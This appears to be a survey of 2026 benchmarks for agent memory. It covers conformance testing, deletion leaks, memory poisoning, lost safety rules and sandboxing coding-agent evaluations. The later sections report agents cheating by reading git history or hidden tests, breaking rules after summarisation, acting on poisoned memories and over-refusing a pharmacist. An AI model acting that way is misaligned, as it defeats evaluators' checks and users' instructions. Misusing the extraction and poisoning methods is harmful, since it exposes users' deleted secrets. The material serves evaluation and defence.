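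## GRAFOMEM and MELT: test suites that others run on their own memory systems

Two versions of the same memory design can score very differently on MERIT, so developers have to test the memory store their agent will use. GRAFOMEM and MELT, two open-source suites from 2026, let them do this by writing an adapter.

### A protocol with ten capabilities

GRAFOMEM began as a benchmark and grew into a proposed standard, with a written protocol, a conformance suite and several stores that follow the protocol. The protocol covers storing and retrieving facts but not the agent that uses them. Each fact has a predicate, a subject, an object and a start date, so the nurse's first job would be (job, nurse, school nurse, 1 March). A fact may also have an end date, a link to the fact that replaced it, and an owner, called a "tenant". Tenants are users or companies that share one system but must not see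 one another's data.

| Capability | What a store that declares it must do |
|---|---|
| Audit | List everything in the store, including replaced facts |
| Supersession | Leave replaced facts out of current answers but keep them in the audit |
| Point-in-time recall | Answer what was true on an earlier date |
| Hard delete | Never return a deleted fact, either in answers or in the audit |
| Tenant isolation | Return a tenant's own facts and nobody else's |
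| Provenance | Record where and when each fact came from |
| Signed provenance | Sign records so that later tampering shows |
| Conflict detection | Flag contradictory facts instead of merging them |
| Cross-session propagation | Carry facts and deletions over to later sessions |
| Concurrency control | Handle simultaneous writes without losing or corrupting data |

A store declares which of the ten capabilities it has, and the suite tests only those. To count as supporting a capability, the store must pass its tests. It must also reject any request that depends on a capability it lacks. For example, a store without tenant isolation must return an error if an application names a tenant. If it accepted the request and ignored the name, the developer would wrongly believe that it kept the users' data separate.

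GRAFOMEM's own results support testing capabilities separately. When facts kept changing and the store could return only a little text, supersession raised recall from 0.281 to 0.867. On a task with no changing facts, supersession made no difference, but replacing a placeholder embedding model with a real one raised recall by 0.51. A developer could not tell from a single overall score whether to work on supersession or the embedding model.

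### Computing the answer key

GRAFOMEM generates the facts first, so its program knows when each one is true and whom it belongs to. This avoids the kind of error that Penfield Labs found in LoCoMo's answer key. A second program, the oracle, computes the correct answers from this information. Suppose the generator has created these facts:

| Tenant | Job | True from | True until |
|---|---|---|---|
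| The nurse | School nurse | 1 March | 10 June |
| The nurse | Hospital nurse | 10 June | No end date |
| Another user | Bus driver | 1 April | No end date |

A question might ask what job the nurse had on a certain date. A fact is a correct answer if it belongs to the right tenant, matches the question's subject and predicate, has started by that date but not yet ended, and is still in the store. For 1 May, only "school nurse" meets these conditions, and for 1 September, only "hospital nurse" does. If the nurse deletes the hospital record in October, a question about November has no correct answer. The school job still ended in June, so a store that brought "school nurse" back as her current job would be wrong. The oracle can compute these answers without a language model.

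The data consists of 135 traces (sequences of operations) with 61,754 turns and 17,612 queries. According to GRAFOMEM's *The benchmark behind the standard*, the generators reproduce it byte for byte on different kinds of computer, and independent validators check it. Every test report includes a hash that identifies the exact version of the data. The hash, which begins with f049820b, is a short string calculated from the data, and changing even one character of the data would change it. Readers can therefore tell that two reports with the same hash used the same data, which they often cannot establish for LoCoMo or LongMemEval.

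A hash does not show that the answers are right. An error in one of the oracle's rules would affect every question that rule covers, and anyone who reran the test would reproduce it. Developers can also tune a store to public test data, although a fresh set, with its answer key, would presumably be easy to generate.

The bigger limitation is that GRAFOMEM supplies facts that are already extracted, so it doesn't test whether a system can extract the nurse's new job from a conversation about trains. An agent using a store with a perfect GRAFOMEM result could still fail to recall the new job because the agent never saved it.

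The tests take little compute. GRAFOMEM loaded the data for six of its ten workloads into one store on an Apple laptop. At the median speeds it reports, the 37,015 writes and 15,342 retrievals would take about ten minutes.

### Counting leaks and missing facts

GRAFOMEM tests deletion and tenant isolation by checking that the store does not return forbidden facts and that it still returns permitted ones. Without the second check, a store that returned nothing would pass.

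Suppose the nurse and another user each have ten facts in a shared store. The isolation test asks for all of the nurse's facts. She then deletes two of them, and the deletion test asks again. These are invented counts for six kinds of store:

| Test | How the store behaves | Forbidden facts returned | Permitted facts withheld | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Searches only the nurse's facts | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Pass |
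| Isolation | Accepts her name but searches everyone's facts | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Fail |
| Isolation | Filters too strictly | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Fail |
| Deletion | Removes the two facts | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 | Pass |
| Deletion | Marks them as deleted but still searches them | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | Fail |
| Deletion | Erases everything about her | 0 of 2 | 8 of 8 | Fail |

Both leaking stores return everything they should, so their recall is perfect and an ordinary retrieval benchmark would miss the leak. A test that checks only for leakage would not catch a store that leaves out facts it should return. *contextgraph conformance*, a suite for a different protocol, has such a test for questions about earlier dates. A system fails if it returns a fact that was not yet true on the date in question, but a system that returns nothing always passes.

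According to GRAFOMEM's *How Conformance Works*, the suite repeats each test with several random seeds, starting with an empty store each time, and calculates a bootstrap interval for each direction. Under GRAFOMEM's *Conformance Requirements (§8)*, the upper end of the leakage interval must not exceed a set limit, and the lower end of the recall interval must reach a set minimum.

When every seed gives the same result, the interval shrinks to a single point. This is appropriate for a store that always behaves the same way, but it overstates certainty for one that leaks occasionally. If a store leaks on 10% of seeds, a tester who tries ten seeds has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of seeing no leak. Resampling ten results of zero leaks always gives an interval from 0 to 0, so the store passes with no reported uncertainty.

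### Which stores leaked

GRAFOMEM's main finding is that a store can declare a capability, accept every call, report success and still leak data. One store marked facts as deleted but left them in its search index and returned them every time. Another accepted a tenant's name but searched every tenant's facts.

The project built the stores that GRAFOMEM describes: one with faulty deletion, one correct and two faulty stores for tenant isolation, and five that handle simultaneous writes in different ways. GRAFOMEM says that deleted data failed to disappear "in most cases we tested" and that it also found the deletion fault in other stores, but it names no product. The published results therefore show that the suite can detect these faults, but not how common they are. The reported leak probability of 1.0 results from how the project designed the faulty stores.

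There is some evidence of the problem in real software. In *erasing what was extracted*, mdproctor describes an adapter for the memory system Graphiti that declared support for deletion. The delete call succeeded but left behind facts derived from the deleted text.

Building faulty stores is still a good way to test a suite, as Goyal and Ray did when they corrupted their own. However, GRAFOMEM reports one result inconsistently. Its article says that the leaky tenant store failed in both directions, while its summary of the paper says that the leaks did not affect recall. A store that searches everyone's facts should still find the nurse's own, unless other people's facts crowd them out of the results. Separate counts for each direction would clear this up.

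The suite also cannot fully test deletion as its makers describe it. GRAFOMEM's home page, *The conformance standard for agent memory*, promises that deleted data is "gone, not merely hidden from reads", but the suite checks only what the store returns. A store that kept the nurse's deleted facts on disk and filtered them out of every answer would pass. The GRAFOMEM protocol is worded more carefully and requires only that nobody can recover the facts by reading from the store.

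### What a signed report proves

At the end of a run, the suite produces a report with the store's declared capabilities, which of those it passed, the data's hash and a digital signature. According to GNS-Foundation's tutorial *Certify your backend in 5 minutes*, anyone can use the signature to verify that the official suite produced the report.

That claim goes too far because, in the command shown on GRAFOMEM's home page, the person running the suite supplies the signing key. The signature proves that the key's holder signed the report and that nobody has changed it since, but the holder could sign a false report without running the test. A signature from an independent tester would be much stronger evidence. The suite can test a live service over the internet without access to its code, so an outsider could test a hosted product if its owner let them connect to it.

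The headline score in the report also needs care. It is the number of capabilities passed divided by the number declared:

| Store | Declared | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1.000 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 0.900 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

Store C scores higher than store B although it does far less. The formula discourages false claims, and GRAFOMEM's *Adapter Guide* advises developers to declare too few capabilities rather than too many. But a buyer who needs deletion has to read the list of capabilities, because the score doesn't show whether a store supports it. GRAFOMEM's reference store appears with 7 of 7 capabilities on the home page and 10 of 10 in the tutorial, and scores 1.000 in both.

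### MELT's adapter and two tracks

*MELT* (Memory Evaluation for Lifecycle Testing) also tests how an agent decides what to remember (Lin, 2026). It grew out of work on ShisaD, an agent program with its own long-term memory. The full set has 217 cases covering 13 aspects of memory, such as correction, contradiction and forgetting. For example, a system should keep a record of an allergy indefinitely but let a one-off doctor's appointment for a cold fade from everyday retrieval.

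MELT's adapter must support seven operations: resetting the memory, taking in raw events, writing a specified record, consolidating the store, querying it as of a given time, generating an answer, and shutting down. The adapter can run inside the harness, exchange text with a separate program, or call a service over HTTP, and the scoring code is the same in all three cases. MELT can also run LoCoMo, LongMemEval and RHELM, a Microsoft benchmark about changing user profiles, and report the results in a common format.

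MemFail's adapter needs only three functions. MELT's longer list of functions allows more tests but also gives the adapter's author more influence over the result. For example, if a memory system has no consolidation command, the author has to decide what the adapter should do instead.

MELT has two test tracks. In the scripted track, the harness gives the system explicit instructions, such as to store "school nurse" as a woman's job in March and replace it with "hospital nurse" in June. It then queries the system for her current job and her job in April. In the agentic track, the harness sends dated conversations, and the system must select what to store. A system that fails to pick up the remark about the hospital will fail the agentic test even if it passed the scripted one. GRAFOMEM tests only the kind of ability that MELT's scripted track covers.

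When a memory system can export its records, MELT checks them to see what the system stored. Otherwise, MELT relies on what the system retrieves, which Lin acknowledges is weaker evidence. If the system does not retrieve the nurse's new job, it may have failed to store that fact or failed to find it.

### Why the ranking reversed

Lin ran MELT and LoCoMo on ShisaD and on Memobase, another memory system:

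| Test | ShisaD | Memobase |
|---|---|---|
| MELT, overall | 95.4% | 44.6% |
| Retrieval in the first three results | 90.3% | 13.4% |
| Correction | 100.0% | 56.7% |
| Contradiction | 100.0% | 13.3% |
| Questions about earlier dates | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Maintenance | 100.0% | 13.3% |
| LoCoMo, all 1,986 questions | 6.2% | 42.0% |

ShisaD was far ahead on MELT and far behind on LoCoMo. Lin sees no contradiction, because MELT tests controlled changes to memory and LoCoMo tests whether the retrieved text supports answers about long conversations. Lin also warns that each figure comes from a single preliminary run. That is a good reason to distrust small differences, but gaps of 36 and 51 points are much larger than the variation between runs in most of the studies above.

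The adapters are a more serious concern, because MELT's makers supplied both and know ShisaD much better than Memobase. Zep scored higher on LoCoMo with its own adapter than with Mem0's, so Memobase might also score higher with an adapter from its own developers. Lin says the team developed the cases independently of ShisaD's code and did not tune ShisaD to them, but also that ShisaD's design centres on the kinds of operation MELT tests. The team's idea of good memory therefore probably shaped both MELT and ShisaD.

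ShisaD's 6.2% on LoCoMo is suspiciously low, because a system that declined every question would score 22.5% if the harness counted refusals in category 5 as correct. ShisaD may have invented answers to many of the category 5 questions, or the judge may have rejected correct refusals. Reading its answers to those questions would show which happened.

The retrieval row has a different problem, which is that high scores mean little. Lin warns that the harness accepts three results, while MELT's built-in cases have at most three sessions. If the nurse's case has one session each in March, June and September, a system can return all three without working out which one matters.

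This makes Memobase's 13.4% harder to explain. The harness may have given no credit for correct facts because Memobase had rewritten them, the same problem that Panthi and Abdelfattah found. Reading some of the records Memobase returned would show whether that is the cause.

The two systems also have exactly the same score on cases about earlier dates. Lin concludes that both are weak at these. That may be right, but identical scores from such different systems could also point to a fault in the test. The score of MELT's simple reference adapter, which always behaves the same way, would be a useful check.

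### What would make either suite a standard

GRAFOMEM's home page compares its protocol to SQL, the standard language for querying databases, which many competing companies implement and independent standards bodies maintain. The page's public registry lists three stores, all the project's own and all self-certified. They show that the suite works with different kinds of storage, but not that an outside team could read the protocol and build a store that passes.

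Governance is also unsettled. According to the home page, the GNS-Foundation oversees the registry and independent certification under the same rules for everyone. But the foundation's tutorial recommends GRAFOMEM Cloud, the project's own hosted store, to readers who do not want to run their own. Competitors would have more reason to trust the registry if they had a say in the tests and the pass marks.

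A standard also needs one definition of each capability. GRAFOMEM's article describes cross-session propagation as deletions carrying over to later sessions, but the home page describes it as knowledge carrying over. A store could do either without the other. GRAFOMEM's *GMP v0.2* says the full text on GitHub is authoritative, so developers should follow it rather than the summaries.

Lin claims less for MELT, calling it a benchmark whose results are useful for diagnosis but unsuitable for a leaderboard. But each suite's maker also makes a system that the suite tests, as Tanguturi does with ATANT. Open code and data reduce this conflict of interest because rivals can run the same tests, but they do not remove it because the makers chose which abilities to test.

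*Conformance evidence* is an example of outsiders adopting a test suite. In it, the developers of a server for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, report results on two dated versions of the protocol's requirements. On the July 2026 version, the server passed all 37 scored scenarios and failed nine of the 13 unscored ones. All nine failures concern an optional feature that this release does not offer. Readers can repeat the run by following the developers' instructions, which check the hash of the test program before running it.

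### An individual Internet-Draft

In July 2026, a proposal for agent memory also appeared on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems*, Infantado and Leroux (2026) set out a common vocabulary and data model called PAMSPEC. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit. Infantado and Leroux state that PAMSPEC is not an IETF standard, a working group or an RFC (a document in the IETF's published series).

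Infantado and Leroux submitted the draft independently as an informational document, according to its source file. It expires on 20 January 2027 unless they update it or something replaces it first. Its status is easy to misread because the website's ready-made citation lists the IETF as both institution and publisher. The draft is also inconsistent about the standard types of memory object, listing seven in one passage and nine in another.

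PAMSPEC is one of several such proposals. The ApertoMemory draft specifies a signed and encrypted format for memories. *Memory Projection Records* (2026) describes a record of what a memory system delivered for a request, and *Agent Persistent State Profile* (2026) covers storage and erasure. These drafts address different parts of the problem, and a developer could in principle follow more than one.

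Conformance to PAMSPEC would not mean the same thing as conformance to GRAFOMEM's protocol. When a user deletes a fact, GRAFOMEM requires the fact to disappear from the audit too. PAMSPEC keeps a "tombstone" in the history. The tombstone can hold permitted details about the record, such as when it was deleted, but not the deleted content. A buyer who reads "conformant" on a product page therefore needs to know which document and version the word refers to.

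Infantado and Leroux define 11 conformance profiles, and the one for evaluation could help benchmark designers even if the draft is never adopted. It requires a sealed snapshot of the memory, which nobody can alter during a test. The snapshot can specify a fixed clock and random seed, so that a question about "last month" refers to the same dates in every run. A system must label any records it creates during the test and be able to list the differences between two snapshots. Researchers could then start each run from the same memory and see what changed, although a hosted model could still write different notes each time.

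## AfterDeleteBench: testing deletion, leakage and other safety failures of memory

GRAFOMEM checks whether a store stops returning a fact after a user deletes it, but by then the agent may have copied the fact into other records. Suppose the nurse gives the agent the door code for her ward, and the agent includes it in a summary of their conversations. If she then deletes her message, the code remains in the summary. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model would still reveal such a code. Tests like this are fairly uncommon. The 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified focus more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling, repairing or deleting it.

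### A deleted code in a surviving summary

Each test has two versions. In one, the harness stores a message containing an invented code, builds a summary of everything in memory, and deletes the message. In the other, a neutral message takes the place of the one with the code, and all the other steps are the same. This second version is a negative control, because a model that never received the code should not be able to produce it. The harness then looks for three kinds of failure:

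- Disclosure: the model gives the exact code when someone asks for it.
- Rewriting: the recovered code goes back into memory as a new record.
- Later recall: the model gives the code in a new session that contains none of the earlier questioning.

In the main experiment, a single question got the code out of Qwen2.5-7B for 136 of 200 invented users (68%). On a second set of 200, with unfamiliar names and wording, it worked for 128 (64%). The control produced no codes in either set.

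These rates do not show how often real agents leak. The harness controlled what was stored, and its "summary" was the text of all the records joined together, so it necessarily contained the full code for most users. For 50 users in each set, the records held only parts of the code, and the model recovered none of those codes. For the other 150 users in the first set, the rate was 91%.

Saleh and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first deleted every summary built from the message and rebuilt it from the remaining records, which reduced all three failures to zero. This was expected, because the harness had kept a complete list of which messages went into which summary. A memory system whose notes a language model has rewritten many times may have no such list. The second remedy, a filter that refuses to store the code again, kept the code from being stored again in every case. But the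 model still gave the code in a new session for 68% of the first set of users, because the old summary was still there.

### When only the parts remain

Another experiment tested whether models could rebuild a code whose full text was nowhere in memory. Each code had a region, a word and a number, as in NORTH-FALCON-482 (an invented example). The harness stored the three parts in separate records, with a public rule for joining them. In another condition, it left out the number. The table shows the share of 104 users whose complete code the model recovered.

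| Model | Full code in memory | Three separate parts | Number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 82% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 96% | 92% | 0% |

On a second set of 104 users, the rates for three separate parts were 62%, 86% and 92%, and the last column was again all zeros.

Those zeros don't include partial disclosures, because Saleh and colleagues count a disclosure only if the answer matches the whole code exactly. A reply with two of the three parts scores the same as a refusal, so they report the parts separately. The region and the word each still appeared in the replies for 66% to 100% of users, depending on the model and the set. If the number had three digits, anyone who knew the other two parts would have only 1,000 codes left to try.

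### A zero caused by the scorer

A scoring error can also hide leaks. In the original set-up, the prompt told the model to put its answer in one field, but the scorer read a different one. In a later test of this mismatch, the scorer counted no disclosures for Mistral or Phi-3, although the code appeared in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's 104. When the prompt matched the scorer, the scorer counted 75 disclosures for Mistral and 78 for Phi-3.

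A fault like this is especially dangerous in a safety test, because a missed leak makes the system look safe and nobody has a reason to check. When a scorer wrongly rejects an answer on LoCoMo, the system looks worse, so its developer has a reason to investigate. Anyone running a safety test like this should save the full replies and search all of the text for the planted code.

AfterDeleteBench should be easy to rerun once its code is public, because it uses open-weight models and Saleh and colleagues list the exact versions, settings and random seeds. They plan to release the code once a venue accepts the paper.

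### Deleted facts in the remaining pictures

A fact that someone can infer from other stored data is harder to delete than a code. *MEMLEAK* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who deletes a preference for diving in warm tropical waters. The system removes the text and every picture stored with it. But pictures stored with other facts show a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coast, and a model worked out the preference from these.

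Wang and Zhang tested 300 deleted facts from 38 invented users. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 about each fact, giving it different evidence each time:

| Evidence given to the model | Deleted facts recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 300 |
| Unrelated users' pictures | 1 of 300 (0.3%) |
| The user's pictures for other facts | 36 of 300 (12.0%) |
| The text of the user's other facts | 55 of 300 (18.3%) |
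| The deleted fact's own picture | 146 of 300 (48.7%) |

The remaining text did not reveal 17 of the 36 facts that leaked through pictures for other facts, so checking the text alone would have missed them. Most of the pictures in these tests came from an image generator, but stock photographs gave a similar leak rate of 10.6%.

It is debatable whether all of this counts as failed deletion. Wang and Zhang count any recovery of a deleted fact from the same user's data, even a new inference from a holiday photo that the user chose to keep. Someone who deletes a medical diagnosis would probably agree with them, but someone who deletes a note about diving may well want to keep the photos, and any person looking through those could infer the same fact. Failing to delete a picture that belongs to the deleted fact is a clearer failure, since a system that records which pictures belong to which fact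 can delete them together.

Wang and Zhang also tested a stricter form of deletion, in which a second model looked through the remaining pictures and removed any that hinted at a deleted fact. This lowered the leak rate from 12.0% to 2.0%, but users lost 21% of their remaining pictures.

### Why planted codes are easier to score

A planted code has only one correct form, so a program can search every reply for it and anyone can re-score the results. If the code is random and long enough, a model is also very unlikely to guess it.

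A secret can be revealed in many ways. Suppose the nurse deletes the fact that she has depression. A search of the replies for "depression" would miss "She takes sertraline", which gives the fact away, and would flag "I have no record of depression", which may reveal nothing.

Wang and Zhang therefore used three LLM judges and took the majority verdict, which agreed with human annotators on 92% of a sample of 100 answers. But when one judge saw a leak and the other two did not, the humans agreed with the majority only 37.5% of the time. Such errors matter most when leaks are rare. Five of the six facts that leaked after the stricter deletion had not leaked before it, and Wang and Zhang suggest variation in the judges as one cause.

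### One memory with several users

*GateMem* (2026) tests agents that many people share, in medical, office, education and household settings. A patient's relative, for example, may be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the test results. The benchmark has 91 generated histories, with an average of 223 turns and 13 people each, and 2,218 questions. It reports three rates:

- Utility (U) is the share of legitimate requests that the agent answers correctly and completely.
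- Access violations (A) are the share of improper requests for which the agent reveals protected information, or does not refuse or redact its answer.
- Forgetting failures (F) are the share of questions about deleted information for which the agent reveals it, or does not respond that it has no such memory.

The overall score is U × (1 − A) × (1 − F). These are the medical results with GPT-5.4, in percent:

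| Memory | U | A | F | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 91.4 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 80.1 |
| Search | 64.8 | 25.0 | 7.9 | 44.7 |
| Search with access rules | 37.1 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 31.8 |
| Mem0 | 38.1 | 28.1 | 5.6 | 25.8 |

Adding access rules to the search more than halved the violations, but the share of legitimate requests that the agent answered properly fell from 64.8% to 37.1%. In one example, the agent refused to give a pharmacist a patient's current medication list. An agent that refused everybody would have no access violations, so it would rank first on a safety score that ignores needless refusals. *GateMem*'s formula gives that agent zero because its utility is zero, and the benchmark also measures how often agents decline legitimate requests.

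Agents with the same overall score can still differ in important ways. An agent that answers half the legitimate requests and never leaks scores 50%, as does an agent that answers all of them, forgets everything it should, and fails half the access checks. A hospital would surely prefer the first, so it needs to see the separate rates for answering, forgetting and access checks.

The violation rates also include some harmless mistakes. If an agent tells an unauthorised relative "I have no record of that", it reveals nothing, but the response counts as a violation because the agent should have refused. Counting leaks separately from wrong kinds of refusal would be more informative.

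Keeping the full history usually gave the best overall score, but this method depends heavily on the model's judgement. In the office setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the full history answered 88.3% of legitimate requests properly but failed 69.0% of the access checks. GPT-4o judged all these answers, and on a sample its results were within about one percentage point of human annotators' results. Like LongMemEval, *GateMem* will need a new judge in January.

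### Untrusted content that stays in memory

An agent may read a stranger's document, store an instruction from it as if the user had given it, and act on it weeks later. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. A useful benchmark has to test separately whether the instruction enters memory, whether the agent retrieves it later, and whether it changes what the agent does.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) did this for five memory systems over 155 task sequences. In the main test, the agent came across one piece of malicious text during the first task, then continued with ordinary work. The table gives results, in percent, for 93 of the sequences with GPT-5.6 Luna. Memora here is a memory system, not Uddin and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.

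| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, but its effect on later work varied widely, so a test that only checked storage would have missed most of the difference. The ranking of Letta and Graphiti also depends on the measure. The text affected fewer sequences with Letta, but it tended to affect many tasks in those sequences. Which is worse depends on whether a single wrong action does most of the damage.

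*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to store and retrieve more aggressively are easier to exploit. A-MEM and Memora fit that pattern. A developer could therefore improve a poisoning score just by making the memory retrieve less, which is another reason to measure usefulness alongside safety. Yang and colleagues do report task success, but they had not yet released their code when their paper appeared in November.

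*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether agents can repair a poisoned memory. It ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent framework, memory system and model. On average, the malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the harmful result in 50.3%. Each later task gave the agent a natural occasion to use the stored instruction, so these figures do not estimate everyday risk.

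When the harness then told the agents to clean up, they removed the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases. They did so while keeping all the harmless memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases. With A-MEM as the memory, repair succeeded in 88% to 93% of cases under the OpenClaw framework but only 21% to 49% under the Hermes framework, so a repair score for A-MEM means little unless the framework is also given.

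MemSecBench uses fixed code to check whether a write took place, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge the later stages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with two human annotators on about 91% and 92% of 500 records. But it was also one of the three models tested, so its judgments may be biased in its own favour.

### Safety instructions lost in a summary

An agent can also become unsafe by forgetting. Suppose the nurse says early in a long session that nothing may go to her employer, and the agent later replaces the conversation with a summary that omits this. Such losses grow with each new summary. The agents that Salle and colleagues tested had lost one of their three rules against cheating after the first summary and about two by the tenth. For two of the models, summarising more often did not measurably change task scores, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the loss. *Lost in Context Compaction*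 (2026) reports heavier losses for side instructions in records of coding work, and no summarising method it tested kept more than 28.6% of them.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether losing a rule changes what an agent does. Each of the nine tasks pairs a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, with a later request to break it. Fixed code checks the agent's tool call, for example the recipient's address. The table gives the share of runs that broke the rule, across seven models with 27 runs each.

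| Condition | Rule broken |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule in the full history | 0% |
| History replaced by a summary | 30% |
| Summary, with the rule kept word for word | 0% |

Chen also tested the cause directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary. This rules out the length of the conversation as the explanation. The 30% figure depends on how short the summaries are. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15.

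To check whether keeping the rule word for word made the agents refuse too much, Chen also gave them permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. They completed 99% of these, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

### What a clean result still allows

If an agent's true leak rate is p, the chance that it reveals no deleted codes in 200 independent trials is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149. At 95% confidence, no leaks in 200 trials is therefore consistent with a leak rate of up to about 1.5%, or about 150 leaks in 10,000 deletions.

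The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. Published limits are often slightly higher because a two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% instead of 5%. Saleh and colleagues give an upper limit of 7.1% for the 50 users whose codes AfterDeleteBench's main experiment never recovered, while the approximation gives 6%.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. A deterministic program that passes a test once will pass it 200 times under the same conditions, and the other 199 passes give no information about different cases. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, ran 11 reliability tests 200 times each on their memory system, and 2,199 of the 2,200 runs passed. They rightly say that the repetitions do not support an estimate of the failure rate. If all 2,200 runs had passed, treating them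 as independent would give an upper limit of 0.14% on the failure rate, while 11 different cases, drawn at random and all passed, would give 24%. The repetitions were still useful for finding instability, since the one failure occurred when a component was briefly unavailable.

When an agent's output varies, repeating a case gives testers more information, but only about that case. Two hundred runs with one secret can bound the leak rate for that secret, but not for others. Many benchmarks mix repeated and new cases. Chen's 0% with the rule in the full history comes from 189 runs on only nine tasks. Wang and Zhang's 300 facts come from 38 users, and facts about the same user share pictures, so their intervals are probably too narrow.

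A clean result also applies only to the conditions of the test. Yang and colleagues ran a version of MemoryDojo in which about 50 ordinary conversations came before the tasks, and the malicious text affected none of Letta's 124 runs. Those runs covered 31 task sequences, four times each, so the upper limit on the true rate is between 2.4% (if all 124 runs count as independent) and 9.2% (if only the 31 sequences do). Even the weaker version of the text affected 16.7% of Letta's sequences in the test without the earlier conversations.

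## Agent-memory-bench: publishing the plan before the results

Tanguturi, Lin and the GRAFOMEM project each wrote a benchmark that their own system did well on, and published the rules and results together. Agent-memory-bench, a 2026 benchmark for coding agents, also comes from developers with a competing product, a memory server called recall. They try to compensate by publishing their rules and predictions before any run that counts.

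The benchmark has 34 tasks in which an agent edits code in a repository. Each task depends on something that came up in an earlier session but is not recorded in the code.

### One task and its two solutions

According to agent-memory-bench's *Method*, one task, ts-tz-utc, depends on a timezone convention. The name suggests that the convention is to record times in UTC. If so, the agent might get the code and a request for a function that records when an order arrives. Without the convention, it could reasonably use local time and record 14:00 for an order in Berlin on a summer afternoon, instead of the correct 12:00. After the session, a checker runs the function on timestamps the agent has never seen and compares the output with the right answers. The task passes or fails on that comparison, without an LLM judge.

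Every task comes with one solution that a competent programmer would write without knowing the convention, which must fail, and one that uses the convention, which must pass. Automated tests confirm both results whenever the authors change the code, and they reject any task whose uninformed solution passes. In three tasks, the convention is split between two earlier sessions, so no single record is enough.

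These tests cover only one uninformed solution per task, and an agent without memory might find another that passes, so a run without memory is still necessary. Singh (2026) ran into a related problem in *DreamBench-SWE* with 60 coding tasks that depend on arbitrary details from earlier sessions. In two of the ten task types, an agent without memory passed all 18 attempts, so Singh no longer counts those types as evidence about memory.

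### Keeping the answers out of reach

Telling an agent not to look for the answers is not enough to stop it from cheating. Endor Labs (2026), a security company, tested coding agents on 200 tasks from real projects and told them not to inspect the git history, the record of earlier versions of the code. In one setup, the company still caught agents cheating on 163 of the 200 tasks.

agent-memory-bench therefore gives each session a fresh sandbox that contains the code but no checker and no finished solution. Without this separation, an agent could reach the answers by moving up one folder.

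Singh adopted a similar arrangement after an audit of DreamBench-SWE's first run found that the agents could read files outside their working folder, including the hidden tests and the finished solutions. Although the audit showed only that the agents could access the answers, Singh set the results aside and repeated the run in containers, isolated environments that held only the task's files and the login details for the model. If a container fails to start, the harness records a failure instead of running the agent outside it. Singh also planted a file outside the containers and confirmed that neither the agent nor the model that maintained its memory could read it.

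The containers still had internet access, because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. Singh's prompt told the agents not to make network calls, but Endor Labs' results show that such an instruction may achieve little. Agents could also look up answers to agent-memory-bench online, since its checkers and solutions are public and its description of the sandbox mentions no network restriction. Grok found a LongMemEval answer this way, through a web search. Allowing connections only to the model's server would prevent such lookups.

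### What each comparison rules out

Agent-memory-bench evaluates two products, recall and MemPalace, alongside six other conditions, each of which tests a different explanation for a good or bad result.

| Condition | What the agent gets | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The code and the task | The agent could have solved the task anyway |
| Placebo | Irrelevant text as long as the static file | Any extra text would have helped |
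| Static file | A good CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that the coding agent Claude Code reads | A well-kept file would do as well |
| Instructions only | Instructions for using a memory, with no memory behind them | The instructions caused the change |
| Text search | All the earlier sessions on disk, and the search program grep | Access to the old text was enough |
| Prefetch | Whatever recall finds when the harness searches with the task's wording | The product cannot find the evidence |

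The static file is the main baseline, and each product runs on top of the same file. The placebo has the same number of lines and words as the static file. Yang and colleagues' study of single memory records had no such control.

The instructions-only condition can change how a result looks. Suppose the agent solves 50% of tasks with the static file, 46% with memory instructions but no memory, and 54% with a product. The product beats the file by four points, but the instructions alone lowered the score by four, so the memory itself added eight. That may overstate the memory's contribution, because an agent told to consult a nonexistent memory may waste time looking for it. The same instructions might do less harm when the memory works.

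This subtraction also requires every product to use the same instructions, but agent-memory-bench's *Memory for coding agents, graded by execution* contradicts itself on whether they do. It says in one passage that each product keeps the instructions its vendor ships, and in another that both products get the same text "byte for byte". If the instructions differ, a single instructions-only condition cannot serve both products.

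Prefetch helps explain failures. If recall does badly but prefetch does well, the agent probably never searched or chose poor search terms. Agent-memory-bench calls prefetch an upper bound, which is not strictly true because an agent that has read the code may search with better terms than the wording of the task.

### A corpus that was too easy

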